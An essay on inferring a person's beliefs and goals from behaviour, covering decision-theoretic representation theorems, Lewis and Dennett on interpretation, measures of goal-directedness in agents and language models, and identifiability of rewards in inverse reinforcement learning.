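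A representation theorem starts from conditions on preferences, called axioms. A typical axiom rules out circular preferences, as in Davidson's example of tea, coffee and milk. If a person's preferences satisfy all the axioms, the theorem guarantees that there is a probability function P and a utility function U such that the person prefers one thing to another exactly when it has the higher expected utility. On the usual reading, P represents the person's beliefs and U represents their desires.

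This appealed to philosophers of interpretation because a theorem that recovered a single P and a single U from preferences would solve for both of the interpreter's unknowns at once. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that Davidson and Lewis both relied on a theorem that the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved in 1966, which supports the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory. Elliott denies that Lewis relied on it.

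Davidson preferred Jeffrey's theory to an earlier one by Frank Ramsey because Ramsey's worked from people's choices between bets, and an interpreter cannot offer Kurt a bet before she can speak his language. With Jeffrey's theory, she could begin with which of two sentences Kurt would rather have true. Davidson thought she could use the pattern of these preferences to identify which of Kurt's words meant "not both", and from that work out his words for "and", "or" and "not".

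Jeffrey's theory assigns both probabilities and utilities to propositions, such as "I have a swim with friends". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that the utility of a proposition is its news value, or how glad or disappointed the person would be to learn that it was true. A proposition that is bound to be true is no news, so its utility is 0.

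Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, uses the swim to show how utilities combine. I might get cramp during the swim or I might not. The utility of the swim is the average of the utilities of these two possibilities, weighted by how likely each is if I swim. In general, if A and B cannot both be true, then

U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

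Because probabilities enter into this average, preferences about "A or B" carry some information about beliefs. Broome describes a test that starts with two pieces of news a person would welcome equally and combines each with the same third piece, which the person would welcome more or less than the first two. If the person is indifferent between the two combinations, they consider the first two pieces equally probable. The test doesn't apply when the person would welcome one of the first two more than the other, and then their preferences may not reveal which they think more likely.

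### The same preferences with different beliefs

Suppose Karl is waiting to hear whether his rent will fall (A), stay the same (B) or rise (C). He gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and utilities of 2, 0 and −2.

We now multiply each probability by 1 + U/4 and divide each utility by the same number. For A, this number is 1 + 2/4 = 1.5, so the probability of A rises to 0.45 and its utility falls to 1.33. The formula for combined utilities gives the last three rows.

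| News | Original probability | Original utility | Revised probability | Revised utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: rent falls | 0.3 | 2 | 0.45 | 1.33 |
| B: rent stays the same | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| C: rent rises | 0.3 | −2 | 0.15 | −4 |
| A or B | 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| A or C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B or C | 0.7 | −0.86 | 0.55 | −1.09 |

Both utility columns rank the news in the same order. A is the best, followed by "A or B", then B and "A or C" tied, then "B or C", and C is the worst. So the original and revised numbers represent the same preferences. But with the original numbers, Karl thinks his rent is more likely to stay the same than to fall, while with the revised numbers, he thinks it is more likely to fall.

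This works because each outcome's probability times its utility is unchanged. Any proposition with utility U, simple or combined, therefore gets a revised utility of U/(1 + U/4). The revised utility increases with U over this range, so the order stays the same.

In this example, any multiplier between −1/2 and 1/2 would do in place of 1/4, and A overtakes B once the multiplier exceeds 1/6. Karl's preferences are therefore consistent with any probability between 0 and 0.6 that his rent will fall. Bolker's theorem deals with propositions that can be divided indefinitely, rather than with three outcomes, but the same kind of revision is possible there. The permitted range shrinks to nothing only if utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, and Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people's preferences are like that.

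The revision makes Karl more optimistic about getting good news, but it also makes him dread bad news more. An interpreter could not find out which Karl she was dealing with by showing him more evidence. If he updates his beliefs in the standard way, his preferences after learning e depend on how he ranked propositions that include e, and the revision doesn't change that ranking. In Lewis's simple model, both pairs of functions therefore fit Karl equally well, and an interpreter could choose between them only by appealing to the principle of humanity. That principle might rule out wild optimism, but probably not mild optimism.

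The choice between Karl's original and revised utilities matters if an assistant knows more than he does about rents. Suppose it has learned that the rent will fall with probability 0.6 and otherwise rise, and the landlord offers to fix it at its present level. With the original utilities, turning down the offer has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4. A fixed rent is worth 0, so the assistant would turn the offer down. With the revised utilities, the figure is 0.6 × 1.33 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.8, so it would accept. This problem arises when an assistant combines Karl's goals with its own better information, but not when it merely copies him.

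### Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's trilemma

Decision theorists know several ways to obtain a single probability function. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that none of them helps an interpreter who has only physical facts, because every existing theorem leaves beliefs underdetermined, doesn't apply to real people, or needs information that the interpreter cannot get. They assume that people often have definite beliefs and desires, so an interpreter who cannot recover these has failed.

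Jeffrey's theory leaves beliefs underdetermined, as the rent example shows. This is a problem for Davidson from the first step, because his interpreter needs to know which sentences a speaker holds true before she can apply charity. Suppose that holding a sentence true means giving it a probability above one half. If we revise Karl's numbers with a multiplier of 0.4 instead of 1/4, the probability that his rent will fall rises from 0.3 to 0.54. So the interpreter cannot tell from Karl's preferences whether he holds "My rent will fall" true.

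Hattiangadi and Stefánsson somewhat overstate how far this problem extends. They imagine Karla, who would like a successful career, and ask whether she thinks a successful career and snow in London is more likely than a successful career and snow in Copenhagen. They hold that her preferences could never settle this. But if Karla doesn't care which city gets the snow, the two pieces of news are equally good, so any permitted revision multiplies both probabilities by the same number and leaves the more likely one more likely. Preferences leave the comparison open only if one piece of news is sufficiently better than the other. The problem still affects many of the beliefs an interpreter would care about, since people are seldom indifferent between the outcomes that matter most to them.

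Leonard Savage's 1954 theory does yield a unique probability function, but it places much heavier demands on preferences. Among other things, it requires people to have preferences about what Savage called constant acts, which have the same outcome whatever happens. One such act would produce total bliss for everyone in every possible circumstance, including one in which a meteor has wiped out the human race. Nobody can perform such an act, and few of us have preferences about it. If satisfying Savage's axioms were part of what it is to have beliefs and desires, hardly anyone would have beliefs or desires. Later authors have reduced the number of constant acts required to two, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that even two would be impossible to perform.

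Savage's uniqueness result also depends on assuming that an outcome is equally desirable in every circumstance. Suppose Karl is indifferent between winning a pastry if it rains and winning one if it stays dry. One natural interpretation is that he gives rain a probability of 0.5 and a pastry is worth 6 to him in any weather. Another possibility is that he gives rain a probability of 0.25, and a pastry is worth 12 to him on a wet day and 4 on a dry one. Each bet is worth 3 on both accounts, and only Savage's assumption excludes the second. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* makes the general point that, once utilities may vary with circumstances, the same preferences fit almost any probabilities.

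Another approach is to give the interpreter more than preferences. James Joyce adds facts about which of two propositions a person thinks more likely, and *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* also derives a unique probability function from preferences and such comparisons. A decision theorist can use these comparisons, because they can ask people what they think. But Lewis's interpreter is trying to find out what Karl believes, and the comparisons are already facts about his beliefs.

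Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditional statements instead. A dinner guest might prefer learning that there will be white wine if the main course is chicken to learning that there will be beer if it is beef. We can offer the guest a choice between chicken with white wine and beef with beer, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson can't see what choice would reveal the preference between the two conditionals.

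They also don't think psychologists' theories of how people actually choose would help. Prospect theory, for example, replaces probabilities with "decision weights" and assumes that people simplify a problem before they choose. A person's preferences don't determine exactly which beliefs lie behind the weights or how the person simplified the problem. Researchers can ask their subjects about these things, but an interpreter who doesn't yet know the subjects' language cannot.

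### Near-enough rationality

Elliott replies that Lewis never based his theory on representation theorems, so their failure does little damage to the theory. Lewis did say in a letter that the project of recovering probabilities and utilities from choices had inspired him. But he did not claim that preferences alone determine what a person believes and wants. His interpreter also considers the person's evidence and which beliefs and desires would be reasonable for someone with that person's life.

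Elliott also distinguishes a decision theory from its accompanying theorem. To count as maximising expected utility, Karl's preferences need only match at least one pair of probability and utility functions. The stronger axioms are there to make the theorem provable and, in some theories, to ensure that only one pair matches. Lewis had no reason to require Karl to satisfy them. Elliott thinks the theorems show how unusual the conditions must be before preferences reveal beliefs, which is the opposite of what people hoped to learn from them.

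An interpreter also can't infer preferences directly from choices. Elliott imagines Karl cycling along a path with two lanes when another cyclist comes towards him in the same lane. Karl would most like to change lanes, then to carry on and let the other cyclist go round him, and lastly to stop. To confirm his second choice, we might ask what he would do if he couldn't change lanes. But if Karl discovered that he couldn't, he might suspect that the other cyclist couldn't either, and stop. Removing an option has changed what he believes, so his choice no longer shows what he preferred before. This is why Lewis asks how a person would respond to different evidence, as well as how they would choose from different options.

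The last part of Elliott's reply addresses many critics' assumption that, for Lewis, the correct interpretation is the one that makes a person as rational as possible. It is easy to get this impression from the 1974 paper, where the decision-theoretic version of Rationalization has Karl choosing the best option every time. But Elliott points out that Lewis explicitly rejects it in later writings. According to common sense, people are more rational than not, but they also forget things, miscalculate and take short cuts. Because Lewis thinks common sense defines belief and desire, the right interpretation of Karl is one on which he is about as rational as people usually are.

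If the interpreter had to make Karl as rational as possible, she would have a strong reason to decide that he wants pastry, since on that interpretation he makes no mistakes. On Lewis's view, this perfect consistency doesn't count in the interpretation's favour, because we expect people to do things like forget to check the opening hours or give in to temptation most evenings.

Elliott seems right that the trilemma does not refute Lewis. But his reply relies mostly on the principles of humanity to choose between interpretations that fit equally well, and he acknowledges that Lewis said very little about them beyond a few examples. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson could fairly object that a promise to find further constraints is not yet a solution. Lewis could answer that he offered only a recipe, and that common sense was never precise enough to settle every case.

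Karl can make some mistakes and still count as near-enough rational by common sense, but there is also no standard for how many, or for which of his actions are mistakes. An interpreter who thinks he wants to be fit must treat nine evenings in ten as failures of some kind. That may be too many failures for someone who is more rational than not, or it may be normal among gym members.

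## Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett judged interpretations by how well they predict behavior. On his view, we are right to say that Karl wants pastry if treating him as wanting it lets us predict what he will do. Unlike Davidson's and Lewis's principles, this test provides a score. An interpreter can forecast Karl's next hundred evenings and count how many she gets right.

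### Three ways to predict

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three strategies for predicting what something will do, and calls them stances.

Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. A cook does this when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the materials and assumes the thing will work as designed. We can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But if the clock is filled with liquid helium, we have to return to the physical stance to predict what it will do.

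The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett's procedure has four steps:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will do what furthers those desires in the light of those beliefs.

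The word "ought" serves much the same purpose here as Davidson's charity. For beliefs, Dennett's rule is to attribute every truth that bears on the system's interests and that its experience has made available. We don't believe a man who watched someone load a gun and then says he didn't know it was loaded. To attribute a false belief, the interpreter has to explain how it arose, and the explanation consists mostly of true beliefs. A man may wrongly believe that there is a snake on the next barstool because he correctly believes that he seems to see one. For desires, the interpreter starts with survival, food, comfort and the like, then adds whatever the system believes to be good for it or a means to something else it wants. She assumes at first that the system is perfectly rational and lowers her estimate when she has to.

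If Karl walks past the gym every day, the second step attributes to him correct beliefs about its opening hours. The third attributes to him a desire for food and comfort, which predicts that he will go to the bakery, but also a desire for what he thinks is good for him, which predicts that he will go to the gym. The procedure doesn't specify which desire should take priority, so the interpreter has to look at what he usually does. It also gives little guidance if Karl is weak-willed, because Dennett set irrationality aside in this essay as a particularly knotty problem.

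Dennett warns that speech makes desires look more definite than they are. A diner who asks for baked beans doesn't have a number of beans in mind, and would be surprised if the waiter asked how many. Similarly, when Karl announces at breakfast that he will go to the gym, he may be putting a vague wish to be healthier into precise words, so the announcement may be weaker evidence of his goal than it seems.

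### Thermostats and Martians

Dennett held that something is a believer in the fullest sense if the intentional stance reliably predicts much of its behaviour. This criterion is broad. For example, we can predict that a thermostat will turn off the boiler once it "believes" the room is warm enough. An electrician told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second best, and thinking this way helped the electrician protect a water pump.

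Dennett argued that a thermostat, which most people would say doesn't really believe anything, differs from us in degree. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an online essay about his view, recounts that we could connect the same thermostat to a water tank or a train, and its "belief" would then be about water or speed. Such a swap becomes harder as we give the device more senses and more things it can do, because it then responds to the change. Dennett thought that no single point on the way from the thermostat to us marks the start of real belief.

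Observers also differ in whether they need to attribute beliefs to predict behavior. Dennett imagines Martians so clever that they can predict everything people do from physics alone. To them we are as simple as thermostats are to us. Suppose one of them competes at prediction with an Earthling who has overheard half of a telephone call. The Earthling predicts that a car will arrive within the hour, carrying two people and a bottle of wine. The Martian makes the same prediction by calculating the path of every particle, and cannot see how the Earthling did it with so little information.

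Dennett thinks the Martian, who sees only particles, misses a real pattern in Karl's behavior. Karl might walk to the bakery, cycle there or take the bus, and the particles would move quite differently each time, but he would still end up with a pastry.

The solver in Christiano's easy goal inference problem is rather like Dennett's Martian, since it can look up what the person would do without attributing any goals. If the only reason to attribute goals is to predict behavior, the solver has no reason to attribute any. Dennett would say that it should still look for the pattern in the person's behavior, but it may find more than one.

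### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett uses the Game of Life to explain what he means by a pattern. The game is a grid of cells that switch on and off, and a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and the number of its neighbours that are on. In principle, someone could arrange about ten trillion cells into a computer that plays chess against itself. An observer could predict the computer's moves by applying the rule to every cell for hundreds of thousands of time steps. She could also predict White's move by finding the best one, and she would be right nearly as often with almost no effort.

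She would sometimes be wrong, since the chess program might play badly or stray cells might break the machine. Dennett thinks that people often accept such errors so they can predict faster, and that two people may make this trade-off differently. He imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors, while Brown uses a more complicated one that takes more calculation and expects errors only 5 per cent of the time. Brown says that his pattern is more real, and Jones points out that he is getting just as rich as Brown. Dennett says that there may be no ground for calling one of them right and the other wrong.

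Suppose Jones and Brown bet on where Karl will go each evening. Jones thinks Karl wants pastry, so he always bets on the bakery and loses one time in ten. Brown thinks Karl wants to be fit but believes the gym shuts at seven. Brown has to find out each day when Karl will leave work, but he loses only one time in twenty. Jones could match Brown's record by noticing that Karl's occasional gym visits fall on days when he leaves work early. He would then make the same bets as Brown while still holding that Karl wants pastry.

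Dennett considered it very improbable that two interpretations would do equally well over an agent's whole history, but he thought that if it happened, no deeper fact would settle which was right. The philosopher Jerry Fodor disagreed, holding that beliefs are real only if the pattern we see in behaviour also exists as structures in the brain. If Fodor is right, a tie between Jones's and Brown's interpretations is underdetermination, and examining Karl's brain closely enough could break it, whereas for Dennett the tie would be indeterminacy. Dennett replied that many small processes can produce an orderly pattern without the brain containing a copy of it, just as a bird's wing respects aerodynamics without containing the equations.

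Ties may be improbable for a whole life, but an assistant sees only part of one.

### Putting a number on it

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a formula. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better we can predict a system by assuming it serves a given utility function than by guessing at random.

To compute it, we need to know what someone with a given utility function U would do. Assuming perfect choices would be too strict, since people with goals make mistakes. So MacDermott and colleagues take every level of success that an agent could have at U, and for each level use the policy that is otherwise as random as possible. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.) For a single decision, these policies give each action a a probability proportional to exp(βU(a)). The number β says how reliably the agent picks better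 actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best. The measure is then

MEG = max over β of the average of [log p(a) − log(1/n)]

where p(a) is the probability that the model gives to the action the system takes, n is the number of actions available, and the average runs over what the system does in fact. With several decisions in a row, the terms add up and U(a) also has to include later consequences.

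Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. It runs towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Let U be +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best value of β is log 2, or about 0.69, which gives the right direction a weight of 2 and the wrong one a weight of 0.5. The model therefore predicts the right direction with probability 2/2.5 = 0.8, matching the mouse. The average log probability is

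0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

Tossing a coin gives log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always ran to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum with two options, and one that chose at random would score 0.

The score doesn't change if we double U or add a constant to it, which is sensible because neither change alters what the mouse wants. The score is zero for outcomes the system can't affect.

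Under the formula, Karl's nine evenings in ten at the bakery score 0.37 whether U rewards eating pastry or going to the gym, because β can be negative. Someone who reliably avoids an outcome is as predictable as someone who reliably seeks it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that we could give avoidance a negative score, and Karl would then score −0.37 for fitness. That treats him as someone who wants not to be fit, which is not one of our three interpretations.

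This happens because the measure calculates each action's consequences from the actual state of the world. The gym is open until ten, so going to the bakery counts against fitness even if Karl thinks the gym has shut. Weak will doesn't fit the formula either, because it models every lapse as random and Karl's lapses come regularly at half past seven. The measure was not meant to choose between these interpretations, since MacDermott and colleagues ask to what extent a system is pursuing a goal and leave the question of which goal to inverse reinforcement learning.

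The measure can also be taken as the highest score found in a search over many utility functions. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal in the corner of a small grid from one square to four, which made the task easier. The best policy's score for the real goal fell, because doing well at an easy task is weaker evidence of pursuing it. When they searched for a utility function instead, the score stayed high. The policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so the narrower goal of reaching just those squares predicted its behavior better than the real goal did.

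Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had already formalised Dennett's stance differently. They compare a goal with a mechanical rule such as "turn right at a wall", rather than with random behaviour, and use Bayes' theorem to calculate which explains the behaviour better. In their tests, a triangle moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description was about 900 times as probable as the device description. When it ran in circles, the device description won by hundreds of millions to one. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. Random movement was judged 92 per cent likely to come from a device, although neither description predicted it well. The comparison guards against an error that MEG can make, crediting a simple reflex with a goal because it does better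 than chance. But the result depends on which rules and goals the observer considers and how probable each seems beforehand, and Orseau and colleagues call it a subjective probability.

### Language models in grids and block worlds

Researchers have used related measures on language models. MacDermott and colleagues note that we would learn little from scoring a model on the text it produces, because any system that never acts at random is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so the outcomes have to lie outside the system.

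Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, also wanted to separate trying from ability, since a model that fails may simply be incapable. Their measure is the share of its ability that a model uses:

(actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

Suppose a model's task is to build the tallest tower from two blocks. Random pairs average 15 centimetres, and the model would average 17 if it fully used its measuring skill. If its towers actually average 16, it scores 0.5.

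Everitt and colleagues gave eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic several tasks of this kind, with three to five blocks and 30 runs for each setting. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a random error of about 10 per cent. They tested each skill alone, then simulated how well a model would do if it used all its skills on the whole task. Most models did worse on the actual task than in the simulation. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and then built a poor tower without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

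These models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the method matters more now than the scores. The measure covers only the goal in the prompt, and Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may also have trained the models to keep answers short. As with Karl, a model that stops measuring early may be making little effort at one goal or a good effort at another.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to find out what a model takes its situation to be. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, move one step at a time through grids with walls. Its moves were optimal 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest grids (7 squares wide) and 78.7 per cent on the largest (15 wide). In another test they added a key that opened nothing. The model collected the key in 17 per cent of runs,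 and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. It may have treated the key as a goal, or it may have learned from games that keys usually help, as Arghal and colleagues suspect.

They then trained a second program to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on this reconstructed map. Many of the errors could therefore come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than indifference to the goal, just as an old timetable could explain Karl's evenings. The evidence is only suggestive, because a wrong map will make some wrong moves look right by chance, and the model's moves matched the real grid better overall than they matched the reconstruction. Changing the model's activity at a single layer also had no effect on its behaviour, so it isn't clear that the model used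 the information the program found.

### Can anyone measure goals objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think such a measure shows only how well a formal model fits a system, and they use variations on a mouse example to show this.

In one variation, there is no cheese, so looking for it can't be distinguished from wandering at random. MEG gives both a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard object that this makes every behaviour equally directed at the cheese. But MacDermott and colleagues present the score as a measure of evidence, and when there is no cheese, behaviour provides no evidence for or against the goal of finding it.

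A harder problem is how finely to describe a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. It may want the cheese now or to claim it for later. All of these goals predict the same run down the corridor. We could test some of them by swapping the cheese for a nut, but there will always be a more detailed description that we haven't tested.

Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse. A mouse that sees the other turn away from the cheese has to decide whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the other may be reasoning about it too. The calculation soon becomes too large to carry out. This is a serious practical limit, since most people live among other people, but a quantity can be objective even if it is hard to calculate.

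They think looking inside a network doesn't help identify its goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained another program to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. It did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can realise the same goal in too many different ways for a probe to detect it. The experiment seems too small to support that. Sorting points into two groups is a goal only in a minimal sense, and Arghal and colleagues recovered at least a rough goal location from a model's activity while it was working, rather than from its weights.

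The best answer to the general argument is to accept that the score depends on the observer's choices but deny that this makes it subjective. A train's speed depends on whether we measure it from the platform or from another train, but once we have chosen, the result isn't up to us. Similarly, once we fix the outcomes, the available actions and the model of choice, there is a fact about how much a goal improves our predictions. Dennett himself gave this kind of answer. He called his view a milder sort of realism, and held that even where there is no fact about what someone believes, it is an objective fact that there is none, and why there is none.

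Rajcic and Søgaard could accept most of this. They allow that the measures have practical value as long as people state their assumptions, and Orseau and colleagues never claimed more. Their remaining argument is the point about fine description, which the comparison with trains doesn't answer. "Wants this cheese" can't be converted into "wants not to be hungry" the way a speed measured from one train can be converted into the speed measured from another, and someone who plans to feed the mouse tomorrow needs to know which of the two it wants.

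### Where the person has never been

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who also worked on the block-building study, raised a related objection in the discussion of *Grokking the Intentional Stance*. People worry that an AI system with the wrong goal will do something disastrous that it has never done before. If an agent is just a system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts, then we know that the stance has worked in the situations we have observed, none of which involved human extinction. Shah asks why we should expect it to keep working in a situation that does. He thinks we need something more, such as knowledge of how the system works inside or what its training tends to produce.

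A reply in the same discussion was that we can look for a set of beliefs and desires that also predicts behaviour well in unfamiliar situations. To find one, we would want it to match the processes that cause the behaviour, which requires assumptions about how human minds or AI systems work. On this view, the assumptions add to the intentional stance without replacing it, because the stance still explains what we mean by calling something an agent.

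The reply is reasonable about the word "agent", but it concedes Shah's main point that past success doesn't show that a goal will carry over. That conclusion has to rest on the extra assumptions. MacDermott and colleagues reach a similar view from their own measure. They suggest that a true goal would keep predicting behaviour when circumstances change, while a spurious one would fail, and they leave the test for future work.

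The choice of pattern matters more for an amplifying system than for a forecaster, because an amplifying system acts in situations the person has never faced. Suppose Jones's and Brown's patterns have both correctly predicted what Karl did every evening of his life so far, and Karl now asks an assistant to find him a flat in another city. If the assistant has adopted Jones's pattern, it looks for a flat above a bakery, whereas with Brown's it looks for one near a gym and tells him when the gym shuts.

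Even a goal that predicted Karl's behavior perfectly in the new city would not solve Christiano's problem of deciding which of Karl's actions are mistakes. Jones and Brown each treat some evenings as noise and lose only a few bets on them. But an assistant that used Jones's pattern would help Karl avoid the gym, and one that used Brown's would help him avoid the bakery.

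## What behaviour identifies when the person is assumed rational

Jones and Brown could bet the same way on what Karl will do and still disagree about which of his evenings were mistakes. Inverse reinforcement learning usually avoids this disagreement by assuming a particular planner p, which fixes how reliably Karl pursues whatever he wants. Only the reward function R in p(R) = π is then unknown, and we can ask how much of it a complete policy π reveals.

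The usual setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of the states a person can be in, the actions available in each state, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The probabilities depend only on the present state and the action. With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives one step later is worth nine tenths as much. An optimal policy maximises the expected total of discounted rewards. Reinforcement learning searches for a good policy given a reward function, while IRL searches for the reward function given the policy.

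Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), worked out exactly which reward functions make a given policy optimal. In every state, taking the policy's action and then following the policy must be worth at least as much as taking any other action and then following the policy. A reward that is the same everywhere meets this condition for every policy, because no action can gain or lose anything, so Karl's evenings at the bakery are compatible with his caring about nothing.

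Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which ambiguities more observation could remove. Suppose four states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Subtracting 1 from each and dividing by 3 gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and an optimal agent behaves identically under both sets of rewards in every environment. Amin and Singh call this representational ambiguity and consider it superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents. They put the constant reward in the same category, since an agent that is indifferent to every outcome could happen to act like the observed agent in every environment where we watch it.

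Experimental ambiguity is more serious. It arises when two rewards fit everything a person does in the environments we have observed, but would lead to different behaviour in another. Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can impose any transition probabilities needs only a small, logarithmic number of environments to eliminate this ambiguity. Their proof assumes a perfectly optimal agent whose rewards depend only on its state. The method also requires changing the environment repeatedly, which a psychologist can do with a mouse's maze but nobody can do with Karl's town.

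### What Karl's odds reveal

If Karl were optimal and preferred the bakery to the gym even slightly, he would always go to the bakery. His choices would show which he prefers but not by how much. Most work on IRL therefore assumes Boltzmann rationality, the rule that MacDermott and colleagues used for their mouse. Under this rule, an action's probability is proportional to exp(β × its value), where β again measures reliability.

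Suppose for now that nothing matters after Karl's choice. He goes to the bakery nine times for every visit to the gym, so

9 = exp(β[r(bakery) − r(gym)])

and the difference in reward is ln 9 / β. If β is 1, the bakery is worth 2.20 more to him than the gym. If β is 0.5, it is worth 4.39 more, because a less reliable Karl must care more about the difference to choose the bakery as often. His behaviour reveals only the product of β and the difference. Once we assume a value for β, we have fixed the unit of reward, and for this one choice only a constant remains open.

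An unreliable Karl reveals more about the strength of his preferences than a perfect one, because we assume that he errs less often when more is at stake. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about people who compare two courses of events. Their noisy comparisons reveal how much better one course is, but this depends on the noise having exactly the Boltzmann form, and many other kinds of noise would not reveal it.

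As with the mouse, the rule does not allow for Karl having a false belief or a weak will, so it rules out two of our three interpretations before anyone watches him. With β above zero, he goes most often to the place he values more, which must be the bakery.

### Rewards now and rewards later

Even with these assumptions, we don't yet know that Karl wants pastry. The bakery may be worth more to him because of what happens afterwards.

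Let v(s) be how good it is to be in state s, counting everything that may follow. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, r(s,a) + γE[v(s′)], where s′ is the next state and E is an average over where the action might lead. With β = 1, the Boltzmann rule is

log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γE[v(s′)] − v(s)

and rearranging it gives

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

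For other values of β, we divide log π(a|s) by β.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that v can be any function of the state. Each choice of v gives exactly one reward function that produces the policy π, and every reward function that produces π comes from some choice of v. Counting unknowns suggests why. With ten states and three actions in each, there are 30 rewards to find, but the policy supplies only 20 independent numbers because the three probabilities in each state must add up to one. That leaves ten numbers free, one for each state.

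Strictly, the formula describes an agent that maximises its rewards plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied. In another common version, the agent applies the Boltzmann rule to the value of each action, assuming it acts optimally afterwards. Skalse and colleagues show that both versions leave exactly the same ambiguity.

Suppose Karl's friends meet at the bakery. Whenever he goes there, he spends the next hour with them, and whenever he goes to the gym, he spends the next hour alone at home. Nothing after that matters. We take β = 1 and γ = 0.9. The table compares a reward function on which Karl cares only about pastry with one on which he cares only about company.

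| | Pastry reward | Company reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for going to the bakery | 2.20 | 0 |
| Reward for going to the gym | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for an hour with friends | 0 | 2.44 |
| Reward for an hour at home | 0 | 0 |
| Friends at the bakery: total value of bakery | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Friends at the bakery: total value of gym | 0 | 0 |
| Friends at the gym: total value of bakery | 2.20 | 0 |
| Friends at the gym: total value of gym | 0 | 2.20 |

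While the friends meet at the bakery, Karl goes there nine evenings in ten under either reward function. If the friends start meeting at the gym's café, he still goes to the bakery as often under the pastry reward, but under the company reward he goes to the gym nine evenings in ten.

Many other reward functions fit his original evenings. The only constraint is that the pastry's reward plus 0.9 times the company's must equal 2.20. Karl might dislike pastry, with a reward of −5, and put up with it for the company, which has a reward of 8.

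### Potential shaping

The usual explanation for this freedom is potential shaping, which Ng and two colleagues described in 1999. We choose a number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. This works like a loan at the person's own discount rate. If a state has a potential of 10 and γ is 0.9, the person gains 9 on entering it and loses 10 on leaving it a step later. On entry, that later loss is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the loan makes the state neither more nor less attractive. Over a whole course of events, the discounted additions sum to −Φ for the starting state, which is the same whatever the person does and so can't affect a choice.

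Giving the hour with friends a potential of −2.44 turns the pastry reward into the company reward. Going to the bakery then loses 0.9 × 2.44 = 2.20, which cancels the reward for the pastry, and the hour with friends gains 2.44.

If the loss of 2.20 is attached to joining the friends, it moves with them to the gym, and Karl's behaviour stays the same in the new environment too. In the company reward, the loss is attached to the act of going to the bakery, so it stays there when the friends leave. Nobody can observe the difference as long as going to the bakery always means joining the friends. Shaping itself is therefore harmless, and the problem is not knowing whether a reward is attached to an act or to its outcome.

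### The economists' version

Economists had found the same ambiguity much earlier in models of dynamic discrete choice, such as John Rust's 1987 model of when to replace a bus engine. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, determined how much such choices reveal about the rewards behind them. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, credits them with proving that choices determine the rewards only up to a function of the state, which Cao and colleagues later proved in the language of reinforcement learning.

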